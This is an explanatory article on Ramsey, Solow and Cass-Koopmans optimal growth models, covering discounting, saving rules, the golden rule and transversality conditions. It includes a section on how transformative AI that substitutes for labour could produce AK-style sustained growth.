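# Ramsey, Cass and Koopmans optimal growth models and what they say about transformative AI

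## Saving, discounting and growth: the basic ideas

Optimal growth theory studies how a society should divide its output between consumption now and investment for later. It began with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. He answered with a rule that moves the nation towards "bliss", his name for the highest attainable level of utility. David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans gave the problem its modern form in 1965, and the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model is now central to macroeconomics. Economists have recently applied it to artificial intelligence. Machines that can do human work are a kind of capital, and people must give up some consumption today to build them.

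### Output, capital and a fixed saving rate

Output, written Y, is everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Capital, K, is the stock of buildings, machines and software that people have made to produce more. *The Solow model*, a chapter of a graduate macroeconomics textbook, puts that stock at roughly three times annual GDP. A fraction δ of capital wears out each year, which is called depreciation. People invest whatever they do not consume, so next year's capital equals this year's, minus depreciation, plus investment.

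A production function relates output to the inputs behind it. With labour L, it is Y = F(K, L). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labour yield twice the output. They also assume diminishing returns to each input alone: a second computer helps an office worker less than the first did, and a fifth hardly at all. The most common example is the Cobb-Douglas function,

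Y = K^α L^(1−α),

where α lies between zero and one. In competitive markets α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. With α = 1/3, doubling the capital stock while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%.

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, built a theory of growth on such a function. He assumed that the community saves and invests a constant fraction s of its output, the saving rate. Leave out population growth and new technology, and capital per worker k changes each year by

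sy − δk,

where y is output per worker. The first term is new investment and the second is wear. Because of diminishing returns, each further unit of capital adds less to output and so less to investment, while it adds just as much to depreciation as the unit before it. Capital therefore grows more and more slowly until investment only replaces what wears out, a resting point that economists call the steady state.

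Suppose that in Solow's model people save 24% of output and 8% of capital wears out each year. Capital then settles at s/δ, or three years' output. If the saving rate doubles to 48%, capital rises to six years' output and output per worker ends up 41% higher, but then growth stops again. Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology.

After the saving rate doubles from 24%, people save nearly half of what they make, and their consumption is permanently about 3% lower than before. Saving more looks like a mistake in this case, but most changes in saving lower consumption in some years and raise it in others, and Solow's model has no way to weigh the losses against the gains. Solow also tried a version in which the saving rate rises with the return on capital, but the rate still followed a schedule he had assumed. Angeletos (2004), in the MIT lecture notes *The Neoclassical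 Growth Model*, likewise distinguishes Solow's model, in which people follow a simple rule, from Ramsey's, in which they choose what is best for them.

Once people in the model choose how much to save, the model determines the saving rate. The rate can change from year to year and responds to news about the future, since someone who expects to be much richer has less reason to save now. According to *Dynamic optimization*, the next chapter of the same textbook, the long-run implications match Solow's. But economists can now also say whether one path leaves people better off than another, provided the model includes a measure of how well off they are.

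### Utility, pure time preference and curvature

Utility, u(c), is the well-being that a person gets in a year from consumption c. More consumption always brings more utility, but each additional unit brings less than the one before. The utility of one additional unit is marginal utility, u′(c). To compare whole paths of consumption, economists add up utility over all years, giving later years less weight:

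W = ∫ u(c(t)) e^(−ρt) dt.

The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. It does not include discounting because people may be richer in the future or may not receive the benefit. Ramsey illustrated it with a rate at which enjoyment today counts twice as much as the same enjoyment in a hundred years and four times as much as in two hundred, which requires a ρ of only about 0.7%. At 1%, well-being a century away counts 37% as much as well-being today.

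How quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer is a separate matter. The standard utility function makes the speed constant:

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ), for θ other than 1
u(c) = ln c, for θ = 1.

Marginal utility is then c^(−θ), where θ is the curvature of the utility function, so a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an additional unit by about θ%. At θ = 1 the first formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm, whose marginal utility is 1/c, is used instead. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With θ = 2, that dollar is worth a quarter as much, and utility is −1/c, which approaches zero as consumption grows but never exceeds it. For any θ above 1, well-being has a similar upper limit, however wealthy people become.

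Many economists write η instead of θ and call it relative risk aversion or the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. This one number determines how much people dislike gambles, how much they dislike consuming less in one year to consume more in another, and, for someone judging a whole society, how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich. Using one number for all three is a convenience, and it may not suit them all. Disputes over the value of θ are sometimes disputes about which of the three matters most.

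### Deriving the Ramsey formula

Suppose a person consumes c this year and plans to consume c(1 + g) next year, where g is the growth rate of consumption. The person considers investing one unit of this year's consumption, a small amount relative to c, and consuming the proceeds next year.

The cost today is the marginal utility of the unit, c^(−θ). The investment returns 1 + r units next year, where r is the yearly return after depreciation. Each of those units is worth less than a unit today, for two reasons. The person will be richer, so marginal utility will have fallen to [c(1 + g)]^(−θ); and the benefit comes a year later, so the person divides it by 1 + ρ. If the gain exceeded the cost, it would pay to save more, and if it fell short, to save less. On the best path the two are equal:

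c^(−θ) = (1 + r) [c(1 + g)]^(−θ) / (1 + ρ).

Cancel c^(−θ) from both sides and rearrange:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ.

For small rates this is very nearly

**r = ρ + θg,**

and in continuous time it holds exactly. This is the Ramsey formula, also known as the Euler equation or the Keynes-Ramsey rule.

If ρ = 1%, θ = 2 and g = 2%, the formula gives r = 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. A direct calculation gives nearly the same result. When a person's consumption rises from 100 units to 102 over a year, an additional unit loses about 3.9% of its value, and pure time preference takes off another 1%. A unit next year is therefore worth about 0.952 of a unit now, so an investment must return about 5.1% to make up for the loss. The small difference from 5% comes from compounding. If the market offered 7%, saving a unit would yield nearly 2% more value than consuming it now, so the person would save more. That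 lowers consumption now and raises it later, so g rises. With r still at 7%, the balance returns when consumption grows at 3% a year.

Ramsey considered the same trade, but with consumption postponed only for an instant. He found that marginal utility should fall at the rate of interest, r, without discounting and at r − ρ with discounting. Under constant curvature, marginal utility falls at θg, so the second result becomes the formula above. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, let the saver hold the unit for as long as they like. They show that on the best path, the unit has the same discounted value whenever the saver consumes it, since otherwise the saver would gain by moving more consumption to the better date. The formula determines only how fast consumption grows. Finding its starting level also requires the production function and a condition about the far future.

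People call both r and ρ "the discount rate", but r applies to money, or consumption, and ρ applies to utility. Ramsey already distinguished the two. Anyone who can borrow and lend at r values £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year equally, whatever their ρ, because they can swap one for the other. Someone who weights all years equally (ρ = 0) still discounts consumption at 4% a year when θ is 2 and growth is 2%, purely because people will be richer later.

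### Advice to a planner, description of a market

Economists use the formula in two ways. The first is to give advice. They imagine a social planner who chooses everybody's consumption and investment to maximise total well-being over time. The planner chooses ρ and θ partly on ethical grounds, takes a forecast of growth, and calculates the rate at which to discount future costs and benefits. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses the formula this way, following a 2017 recommendation by the US National Academies to tie discounting to economic growth. Its discount rate changes from year to year with the growth of American consumption, after subtracting climate damage. The growth rate matters a good deal over long periods. With ρ = 1% and θ = 2, damage of $100 in fifty years is worth about $9 today if consumption grows at 2% a year, and about $23 if it grows at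 1%.

The formula's second use is to describe how people save. Here ρ and θ are facts about households, and r is a return one can look up. If the description is true, an economist who knows three of the four numbers can work out the fourth, such as the growth that households expect.

In the textbook case, the two uses lead to the same path. *Dynamic optimization* explains that when markets are perfectly competitive, identical households pursuing their own interests end up with the same consumption and capital that a planner with their preferences would choose. de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, goes further and finds optimal growth within Solow's descriptive theory, because the condition for competitive equilibrium is an Euler equation. One set of equations can therefore answer both kinds of question, which makes it easy to confuse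 them. The rate at which households discount their own future does not show what rate a planner should apply to people not yet born, and savers may be impatient even when a planner has good reasons for a low ρ. In practice the two uses mix, as in the climate study, which gives advice but has an average discount rate over the first decade that matches a market interest rate.

The descriptive use also has a practical weakness, because nobody observes ρ directly. Tannira and Bettencourt consider people who need a minimum consumption c̄ to subsist and get utility only from consumption above it. The effective curvature of their utility is θc/(c − c̄), which becomes very large near the minimum. For a household 25% above subsistence, a θ of 2 acts like 10, so with ρ = 1% the household needs a 21% return to choose 2% consumption growth. An economist who used the ordinary formula would conclude that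 the household was extremely impatient, even though its ρ is the same as everyone else's.

### Transformative AI and diminishing returns

Transformative AI is usually defined by the size of its effects. *ETAI White Paper* (2024) follows Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in defining it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution, over a much shorter time. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a move from an economy in which human intelligence is scarce to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), gives the definition closest to growth theory, in which AI is transformative once it lets capital substitute for labour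 closely enough to drive growth on its own. Here, the term combines these definitions to mean AI that can do most or all human work, with economic effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

The reason such machines matter so much lies in the production function. Today capital piles up as output grows and labour does not, so workers become the scarce input and additional machines achieve less and less. What has kept growth going, on Trammell and Korinek's account, is technology that makes each worker more productive, at about 2% a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Now let machines do everything that workers do. In the simplest case

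Y = AK + BL,

where A is the output of a unit of capital working alone and B the output of a worker. Another unit of capital adds A to output whether it is the first or the billionth. Once capital dwarfs labour, doubling it very nearly doubles output, where in the Cobb-Douglas example it added 26%. The return on saving no longer falls as capital accumulates, so investment alone can sustain growth if A is high enough. Economists call the limiting case, Y = AK, an AK economy.

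When Solow introduced the standard model in 1956, one of his examples was a production function under which capital can produce something without any labour. He found that output per head then grows without limit if the economy is productive enough and saves enough. Textbooks have tended to dismiss the idea. *The Solow model* calls Y = AK implausible because labour earns about two thirds of all income. That is a sound objection to AK as a description of past economies, but not to a claim about machines that would change labour's share.

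Trammell and Korinek, using figures updated to 2025, found no sign that the change has begun. Growth was not speeding up, and capital's share of income had risen modestly if at all. They add that if AI automates research first, the transformation could arrive with hardly any warning in economic statistics. So the figures are evidence against a gradual change already under way, but they don't help much in predicting a sudden one.

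Diminishing returns could also reappear because land and other natural resources do not multiply with machines. Trammell and Korinek estimate these resources' share of income at under 5%. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did everything else, doubling capital would raise output by 93%, so returns would diminish only mildly compared with the effect of limited labour now. A bottleneck, meaning a task or resource that machines cannot expand and that limits total output, would constrain growth much more. Agrawal and colleagues point to work by the economist Ben Jones on three possible bottlenecks in research and innovation: physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace at which people adopt new things.

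## Ramsey 1928: how much a nation should save

The Ramsey formula gives the growth rate of consumption on the best path, but not how much a society should save in the first year. Ramsey answered that question in 1928 with a different rule, which contains neither an interest rate nor a rate of pure time preference. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save £300.

People easily confuse the rule with the formula because they share a name. Ramsey's paper contains the equation from which the formula follows, but he used it as a step towards something else. Cherrier and Duarte find in *How the "Ramsey formula" came to define time discounting in economics (1950-2000)* that the formula became a standard way to set discount rates only in the 1990s, when economists were debating climate models. Ramsey's paper had little effect at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey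 and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) attributes this to the Great Depression, when economists wanted to know how to get people back to work, because Ramsey had assumed full employment.

### What Ramsey assumed

Ramsey imagined a community that lasts forever, with a constant population whose tastes never change. People enjoy consumption and dislike work, and he added up the difference over all years. He assumed that there is no technical progress except what capital accumulation brings about, that no war or earthquake destroys the capital, and that no later generation squanders it. He also ignored inequality by assuming that total satisfaction depends only on total consumption and total work.

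Ramsey gave every year's well-being the same weight. Discounting later enjoyments, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, although he allowed that the existence of future people is less certain. Economists still disagree about this. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) contrast Ramsey's view with that of Kenneth Arrow, who reluctantly accepted an argument by Koopmans against treating all generations equally.

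### Adding up an endless future

Equal weights create a mathematical problem. One unit of utility every year forever and two units every year forever both add up to infinity, so a planner looking for the largest total cannot tell which future is better.

Ramsey's solution was to add up how far each year falls short of bliss and make that total as small as possible. Suppose one plan falls short by 5, 3 and 1 units in its first three years, another falls short by 4, 4, 2 and 1 units in its first four, and each stays at bliss afterwards. Both bring infinite utility, but their shortfalls add up to 9 and 11, so the first plan is better.

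Enjoyment could stop rising because more capital no longer increases income or leisure, or because people already have all the income and leisure they can use. It might also rise for ever towards a limit without reaching it. In each case, Ramsey called the upper limit of enjoyment "bliss". He dismissed the possibility that enjoyment rises without limit, because he thought economic causes alone could produce only a finite amount of it. A nation that stays well below bliss for ever has an infinite total shortfall, so it must save enough to reach bliss or approach it. But it should not save everything, because the faster it saves, the less it enjoys now.

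### Deriving the saving rule

Write Y for output, c for consumption and B for bliss, and keep the amount of work fixed. The planner wants to minimise

∫ (B − u(c)) dt.

Capital keeps rising until the nation reaches bliss. Ramsey could therefore go through the levels of capital one by one instead of the years, a change of variable that Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, calls elegant. The nation saves Y − c a year, so adding a small amount of capital dK takes dK/(Y − c) years, and the total shortfall becomes

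∫ (B − u(c)) / (Y − c) dK.

The fraction is the shortfall that people put up with for each unit of capital they add. At any given level of capital, output is already fixed, and the planner only has to choose the c that makes the fraction smallest. Higher consumption reduces the shortfall on top, but it also reduces the saving underneath. Setting the derivative with respect to c equal to zero gives the 1928 saving rule:

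**(Y − c) u′(c) = B − u(c).**

Saving times the marginal utility of consumption equals the gap between bliss and present utility. If people can choose how much to work, present utility is the utility of consumption minus the disutility of work. They then work until the disutility of a little more work equals the utility of what it produces.

Ramsey illustrated the rule with a table of a family's utility:

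| Yearly amount | Total utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (bliss) |

Ramsey headed the first column "family income", but Otaki points out in the Japanese essay *フランク・ラムゼー覚書* that it should read "consumption", which is how Ramsey's calculation uses it. Suppose the family has £500, spends £200 and saves £300. Its utility is 3, five units below bliss. Ramsey fitted a curve through the nearby entries and found that at this level one more pound of spending adds about 1/60 of a unit of utility. The rule holds because 300 × 1/60 = 5, the family's distance from bliss.

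The table also allows a rough check without the curve. A family that spends £200 falls short by 5 units while adding £300 to its capital, or 0.0167 units per pound saved. The ratio would be 0.0171 if it spent £150 and 0.0200 if it spent £300, so £200 is the best of the three because it gives the lowest ratio.

Ramsey offered the numbers only as an illustration and admitted that the saving was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". A somewhat different guess about bliss would not change the saving much. With bliss at 9 instead of 8, the same curve gives about £324.

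Some of the things Ramsey left out would call for even more saving, including population growth and inventions that raise the level of bliss by creating new pleasures. Inventions that make income easier to earn would call for less, because a nation that will soon be more productive has less need to save beforehand. Ramsey thought the most serious omission was the risk that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. He argued that assuming a low interest rate could not account for this risk, since a disaster destroys the capital as well as the interest.

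### Keynes's argument and the missing interest rate

The economist John Maynard Keynes, Ramsey's colleague at Cambridge and editor of the journal that published the paper, showed him how to reach the rule without calculus. Suppose the family in the example spends one more pound this year, which adds 1/60 of a unit of utility. It then saves £299 instead of £300 and needs another 1/300 of a year, about 29 hours, to catch up. From then on it follows its original plan 29 hours late. Over its whole future it spends 29 more hours at its present utility of 3 and 29 fewer hours at bliss, so it loses 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. This loss equals the gain from spending the extra pound, so the family has no reason to change its plan.

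The argument also explains why the interest rate does not appear in the rule. A higher rate brings the family to bliss sooner, but it does not change what the family loses from a 29-hour delay. However long it takes to reach bliss, the family swaps 29 hours there for 29 hours at its present level. Ramsey thought the rule's most remarkable feature was that the amount to save out of a given income does not depend on the interest rate, unless the rate is zero. He added that in a socialist state the interest rate would help planners make the best use of existing capital, but would not directly guide how much of the nation's income to save.

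Otaki thinks Ramsey made a slip here. People choose consumption and saving together, and both depend on income, which depends on what capital earns. Otaki writes output as rK and shows that the best level of consumption rises with output, so the interest rate must matter after all.

The mathematics is right, but it refutes a stronger claim than Ramsey's, which was only about saving "out of a given income". With income fixed at £500, c is the only unknown in the rule, so solving for c gives both consumption and saving without using r. If r rises and the same capital brings in £600, the family should save a different amount because its income has changed.

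### When output is proportional to capital

The rule becomes especially simple with the standard utility function and θ above 1. Utility can then be written as

u(c) = −c^(1−θ) / (θ − 1),

which rises towards zero as consumption grows, so bliss is zero. Marginal utility is c^(−θ). Putting both into the saving rule gives

(Y − c) c^(−θ) = c^(1−θ) / (θ − 1),

and therefore

Y − c = c / (θ − 1).

Saving is 1/(θ − 1) times consumption, which makes it **1/θ** of output. The nation should save 50% of output at θ = 2 and 67% at θ = 1.5. Ramsey also worked out this case for a community with constant wages and a constant interest rate.

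In an AK economy where capital does not wear out, r = A. With r = 5% and θ = 2, a nation that saves half its output grows at 2.5% a year. If r were 50%, it would still save half but would grow at 25% a year. Both growth rates satisfy the Ramsey formula, which reduces to r = θg when ρ is zero.

We can test whether saving half is best by comparing it with other rates. Suppose output starts at 100, with r = 5% and θ = 2, so that the shortfall in any year is 1/c. The total shortfall is 1.25 if the nation saves 20%, 0.80 if it saves 50% and 0.95 if it saves 70%. A nation that saves half starts by consuming 50 instead of the 80 it would consume if it saved 20%, and its consumption takes about 31 years to catch up. Without discounting, the higher consumption in all the years after that outweighs the early sacrifice.

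The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no country saves as much as 67%, though it does not treat the figure as unbelievable. The figure is not directly comparable with official saving rates, partly because capital in this model includes education, knowledge and natural resources. National accounts count much of the spending on these as consumption or leave it out.

### Finite lives and discounting

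In the second part of his paper, Ramsey considered a person who lives for a limited time. The same equation applies, but a lower number replaces B (bliss), so the person saves less than an immortal community would. Someone who lives long enough saves at first and later runs the savings down, which Ramsey called "splashing".

Ramsey also worked out what happens if people discount future utility, though he objected to doing so. He insisted on a constant rate, because otherwise generations would disagree. Suppose each generation discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and later years at a low one. People in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, but people in 2000 would compare them at the high rate and would want to abandon the 1928 plan.

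Keynes's argument no longer works with discounting. The family loses its 29 hours at bliss in the distant future, where they now count for less, so it matters how soon the family gets there. When output is proportional to capital, the best share to save becomes

(r − ρ) / (θr).

The share of income saved depends on the ratio of ρ to r, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With θ = 2 and r = 5%, the share falls from 50% at ρ = 0 to 40% at ρ = 1% and 20% at ρ = 3%.

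Ramsey showed that discounting the future has the same effect on saving as placing less value on high incomes. The planner raises marginal utility to the power r/(r − ρ) and then applies the undiscounted rule. With r = 5% and ρ = 1%, the power is 1.25, which raises θ from 2 to 2.5 and gives a saving rate of 1/2.5, again 40%.

If ρ is greater than r, people use up their capital and borrow what they can, and their consumption falls towards the lowest level on which they can survive. Ramsey ended the paper by considering families that differ in patience, and predicted that they would divide into a rich class and a poor one.

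A small ρ hardly lowers saving when θ is close to 1. With θ = 1, r = 5% and ρ = 0.1%, the nation should save 98% of its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this figure outlandish, especially because it applies however poor the nation starts out. A family just above starvation would have to save the same share as a wealthy one.

### Ramsey's talk to the Apostles

Ramsey seemed to take the opposite view of discounting three years before the paper appeared, in a talk on 28 February 1925 to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. He said that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that this is a long way off, and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

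Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers three explanations. Ramsey may have changed his mind between 1925 and 1928, or he may have presented a more respectable view for an academic journal. The third, which the economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested, is that in the talk Ramsey was describing how he personally felt about the future, while in the paper he was asking how a society should treat it. Dasgupta finds this third explanation entirely convincing.

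The 1928 paper supports Akao's reading. Ramsey condemns discounting on its first page and later describes people who discount their own future and care less about their heirs than about themselves, and he evidently saw no contradiction between the two. The talk is also weak evidence of a settled position on national saving, since Marouzi (2022, *Frank Plumpton Ramsey and the Politics of Motherhood*) describes talks to the Apostles as mostly informal investigations, unlike ordinary scholarly work. Ramsey may still have changed his mind, because nobody has produced a statement in which he explains the difference.

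### If there is no bliss

Ramsey's method needs a finite level of bliss, and with logarithmic utility (θ = 1) and output proportional to capital there is none. With r = 5% again, a nation that saves 99% of its output starts with a tenth of the consumption of one that saves 90%, but its consumption grows at 4.95% a year instead of 4.5%. Its consumption catches up after about 510 years and its total utility after about 1,020, and it stays ahead from then on. A nation that saves 99.9% eventually overtakes them both. The same is true of any saving rate below 100%: a higher one eventually overtakes it. But a nation that saved 100% would never consume anything, so no plan is best.

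Even if utility has a ceiling, the total shortfall from bliss may be infinite. Ramsey had argued that a nation could get as close to bliss as it liked by saving a small amount each year: one unit in the first year, half a unit in the second, a third of a unit in the third, and so on. These savings add up to unlimited capital, but so slowly that the shortfalls can also add up to infinity. The HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* calls this the Achilles heel of Ramsey's method and credits the economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty with demonstrating it in 1962.

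In a Cobb-Douglas economy with α = 1/3, a constant workforce and capital that does not wear out, for example, output in the long run grows only with the square root of time, even if people invest everything. With θ = 2, the yearly shortfall is 1/c, which can shrink at best about as fast as 1/√t. The total shortfall over an endless future is therefore infinite under every plan, and Ramsey's method cannot choose between them. In this economy the method works only if θ is above 3.

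The method still works here if capital depreciates, because beyond some level of capital an additional machine takes more output to maintain than it produces. The nation then has a maximum sustainable level of consumption, and bliss is the utility at that level, even if people could always enjoy more. This is the first of Ramsey's routes to bliss, and it works for any θ. An AK economy has no such maximum as long as capital produces more than it loses through wear, so whether bliss is finite depends on the utility function.

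In 1965 the economist Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way to compare plans without using bliss. One plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total of utility is always at least as high. This overtaking criterion can rank many plans whose totals are infinite, but not all of them. The HET Website gives the example of two plans, one with yearly utilities of 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and the other with 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4 and so on. The first is ahead after every odd year and the second after every even year, so neither stays ahead. With logarithmic utility in the AK economy, the criterion also gives no best plan, since for every plan there is a better one with slightly more saving.

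Discounting solves that problem, since a ρ of 1% lowers the best share from an impossible 100% to 80%. Such difficulties gave economists a mathematical reason to discount utility, whatever they thought of the ethics. Koopmans studied these difficulties in the same year as von Weizsäcker. Duarte (2013), in *A Path Through the Wilderness*, traces how discounting, which economists had condemned as unfair to later generations, became a technical requirement of their models.

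## Cass and Koopmans 1965: growth with discounting and a rising population

Ramsey assumed a constant population and objected to discounting. In 1965, David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans each allowed discounting and asked Ramsey's question about Solow's economy, in which the population grows and capital has diminishing returns. They proved that from any initial stock of capital there is a single best path, and that it leads to a steady state.

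Cass wanted to use a new technique by the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin for steering a system along its best path. *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, Spear and Young's history of the model, quotes him recalling that he learned of Ramsey's paper only after writing the first chapter of his thesis. Koopmans (1965), in *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, was more concerned with ethics. He proposed "logical experiments" in which he would apply different ways of weighing generations to a simple economy and compare the results before choosing between them.

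### The planner's problem

Let the population L grow at a rate n, and write c for consumption per person, k for capital per person and f(k) for output per person. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive and discounts the sum:

W = ∫ L(t) u(c(t)) e^(−ρt) dt.

If the population starts at 1, then L(t) = e^(nt), and the total becomes

W = ∫ u(c(t)) e^(−(ρ−n)t) dt.

The rate ρ discounts each person's utility, which is then summed over everyone alive. With ρ = 2% and n = 1%, a person next year counts 2% less than a person today, but there are 1% more people, so next year as a whole counts only about 1% less. Koopmans discounted average utility without weighting it by population, so his rate equals ρ − n in this notation. His zero rate gives every year the same weight however many people are alive, which corresponds to ρ = n.

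Total capital grows by output minus consumption and depreciation. Capital per person also becomes thinner as the population grows, because newcomers need equipment too. This gives the capital equation,

**dk/dt = f(k) − c − (n + δ)k.**

The other equation is the Ramsey formula. An additional unit of capital produces f′(k) a year and loses δ through wear, so r = f′(k) − δ, and the formula becomes

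**(dc/dt)/c = (f′(k) − δ − ρ)/θ.**

Population growth does not appear in this equation because it has two effects that cancel. It spreads the proceeds of today's saving over more people, so each person gets less, but correspondingly more people benefit.

### The phase diagram

These two equations describe how capital and consumption change from any starting point. Economists draw the result as a phase diagram, with k on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical.

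Capital per person, k, stays constant when consumption per person is c = f(k) − (n + δ)k. This curve rises from zero while additional capital produces more than its own upkeep, then peaks and falls back to zero where upkeep takes all of output. If consumption is above the curve, too little output is left to maintain capital per person, so k falls, and if consumption is below the curve, k rises.

Consumption stays constant when capital is at the level where f′(k) = ρ + δ, drawn as a vertical line. Consumption grows to the left of the line, where capital is scarce and its return net of depreciation exceeds ρ, and shrinks to the right. The line crosses the hill at the steady state, where neither capital nor consumption changes.

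Suppose the economy starts with less capital than that. The planner inherits k but chooses the initial c. If c is too high, consumption soon rises above the hill and the economy begins to use up its capital. As capital becomes scarcer its return rises, so by the consumption equation, consumption grows even faster. Capital runs out at a definite date and consumption collapses to zero. The planner could have avoided the collapse by consuming slightly less beforehand, so this path cannot be the best.

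If initial consumption is too low, capital grows past the steady state. Its return falls below ρ, and consumption starts to fall towards zero as the economy moves to the right-hand foot of the hill. Eventually people use everything they produce to maintain an enormous stock of machines and equip new workers with them.

Exactly one level of initial consumption, between those that lead to these two failures, takes the economy to the steady state. Koopmans showed that capital and consumption then both rise throughout if the economy starts with less capital than in the steady state, and both fall if it starts with more. This route is called the saddle path because a marble rolling on a saddle comes to rest in the middle only if it rolls exactly along the centre line. Economists often find the initial level by trial and error, as in QuantEcon's online lecture *Cass-Koopmans Model*. They guess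 a value, run the equations forward, then try a lower value if capital runs out and a higher one if it overshoots.

### The golden rule and the modified golden rule

Now let technology make each worker more productive at a rate g. In the long run consumption per person also grows at g, and output and capital grow at n + g. The diagram stays the same if its axes measure capital and consumption relative to productivity. The return at the steady state is

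**r = ρ + θg,**

which economists call the modified golden rule. Without productivity growth it is simply r = ρ.

Suppose the capital share is 1/3, depreciation is 5%, ρ = 2%, θ = 2, productivity growth is 1.5% and population growth is 1%. The net return on capital is then 2% + 2 × 1.5% = 5%, and the gross return, which also covers depreciation, is 10%. Since the owners of capital receive a third of output, the capital stock must equal (1/3)/0.10, or 3.3 years' output. Gross investment must be 5% + 1% + 1.5% = 7.5% of the capital stock each year to cover depreciation and keep up with population and productivity growth. Gross saving is therefore 7.5% × 3.3, or 25% of output.

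The ordinary golden rule, associated with the American economist Edmund Phelps, gives the steady state with the highest consumption, where r = n + g. In this example, that means a return of 2.5%.

| | Modified golden rule | Golden rule | Right-hand foot of the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | 5% | 2.5% | −2.5% |
| Capital in years of output | 3.3 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Gross saving rate | 25% | 33% | 100% |
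| Capital | 100 | 154 | 800 |
| Output | 100 | 115 | 200 |
| Consumption | 100 | 103 | 0 |

The last three rows compare levels at the same state of technology, with the modified golden rule set to 100. People have 54% more capital at the golden rule than at the modified golden rule, but consume only about 3% more.

The planner stops short of the golden rule because people would have to give up consumption to reach it. Suppose the planner is at the modified golden rule and adds one more unit of capital, which returns 5% a year. Reinvesting half of the return makes the added capital grow at 2.5% a year, as fast as the rest of the economy. People consume the other half, which is 0.025 units in the first year and grows at 2.5% a year. Discounted at 5%, this consumption is worth 0.025/(0.05 − 0.025) = 1 unit, exactly what people gave up to add the capital. Any further unit would return less, so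 it would provide consumption worth less than what people gave up.

According to the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, keeping capital above the golden-rule level by some margin for ever is a mistake whatever the discount rate, because people could consume part of the surplus now and still have more to consume in every later year. Ray (2010), in *The Phelps–Koopmans theorem and optimality*, re-examines the theorem for a wider range of production functions.

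### Ruling out endless saving

A planner who consumes too much eventually runs out of capital. In the calibrated economy, if consumption starts 1% above its steady-state level, capital is about 9% below its own steady-state level after twenty years and runs out after about forty. If the planner consumes too little, the path satisfies both differential equations forever, with capital and consumption always positive.

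The transversality condition rules it out. It requires the present value of capital to shrink to zero in the far future:

e^(−(ρ−n)t) u′(c) k → 0 as t → ∞.

Here u′(c) is the value of another unit of consumption at date t, and the exponential discounts it to today. If the product stays above zero, the planner forever holds valuable capital that nobody will consume. At the modified golden rule, the capital stock grows at 2.5% a year while people discount it at 5%, so its present value shrinks by 2.5% a year. On the path towards the right-hand foot of the hill, the return eventually approaches −2.5% while the stock still grows at 2.5%, so its present value rises by about 5% a year.

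Koopmans at first missed the need for such a condition. In the version he presented at a Vatican conference in October 1963, he claimed that every path except the best one would run out of capital or consumption at some definite date. In the printed proceedings, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the French economist Malinvaud told him this was wrong. Malinvaud said that with logarithmic utility, a whole family of paths could satisfy the equations without ever breaking the limits on capital and consumption, but only one of them satisfied the additional condition and was optimal.

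Koopmans's published paper requires the path to converge to the steady state. Spear and Young think he took this from a draft of Cass's thesis, which Cass's supervisor Hirofumi Uzawa had probably given Koopmans after a meeting in Boston that December. The change between the two versions is documented, and Koopmans credited Cass in a footnote with independently obtaining several of the results. Spear and Young admit that their account of how the draft reached Koopmans is conjecture.

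Cass later warned economists against treating the transversality condition as necessary in every problem. Ramsey's undiscounted problem has an optimum that violates it, and so does Koopmans's model when ρ = n and there is no productivity growth. In that case, the best path in Koopmans's model leads to the golden rule, where capital grows as fast as people discount it, so its present value approaches a positive number rather than zero.

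### Equal weight for every person

Koopmans could solve that undiscounted case because he had found a replacement for Ramsey's bliss. He subtracted the utility of the golden rule from each year's utility and added up the differences. Ramsey had to assume that people or machines would reach saturation, whereas the golden rule exists in any economy of Solow's type. Koopmans thought the golden rule was easier to imagine than saturation.

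The method gives every generation the same weight, but later generations are larger, so each person in them counts for less. A planner who wants to weight people equally must set ρ = 0. Koopmans proved that in his model, with a growing population and constant technology, no best path exists when ρ = 0.

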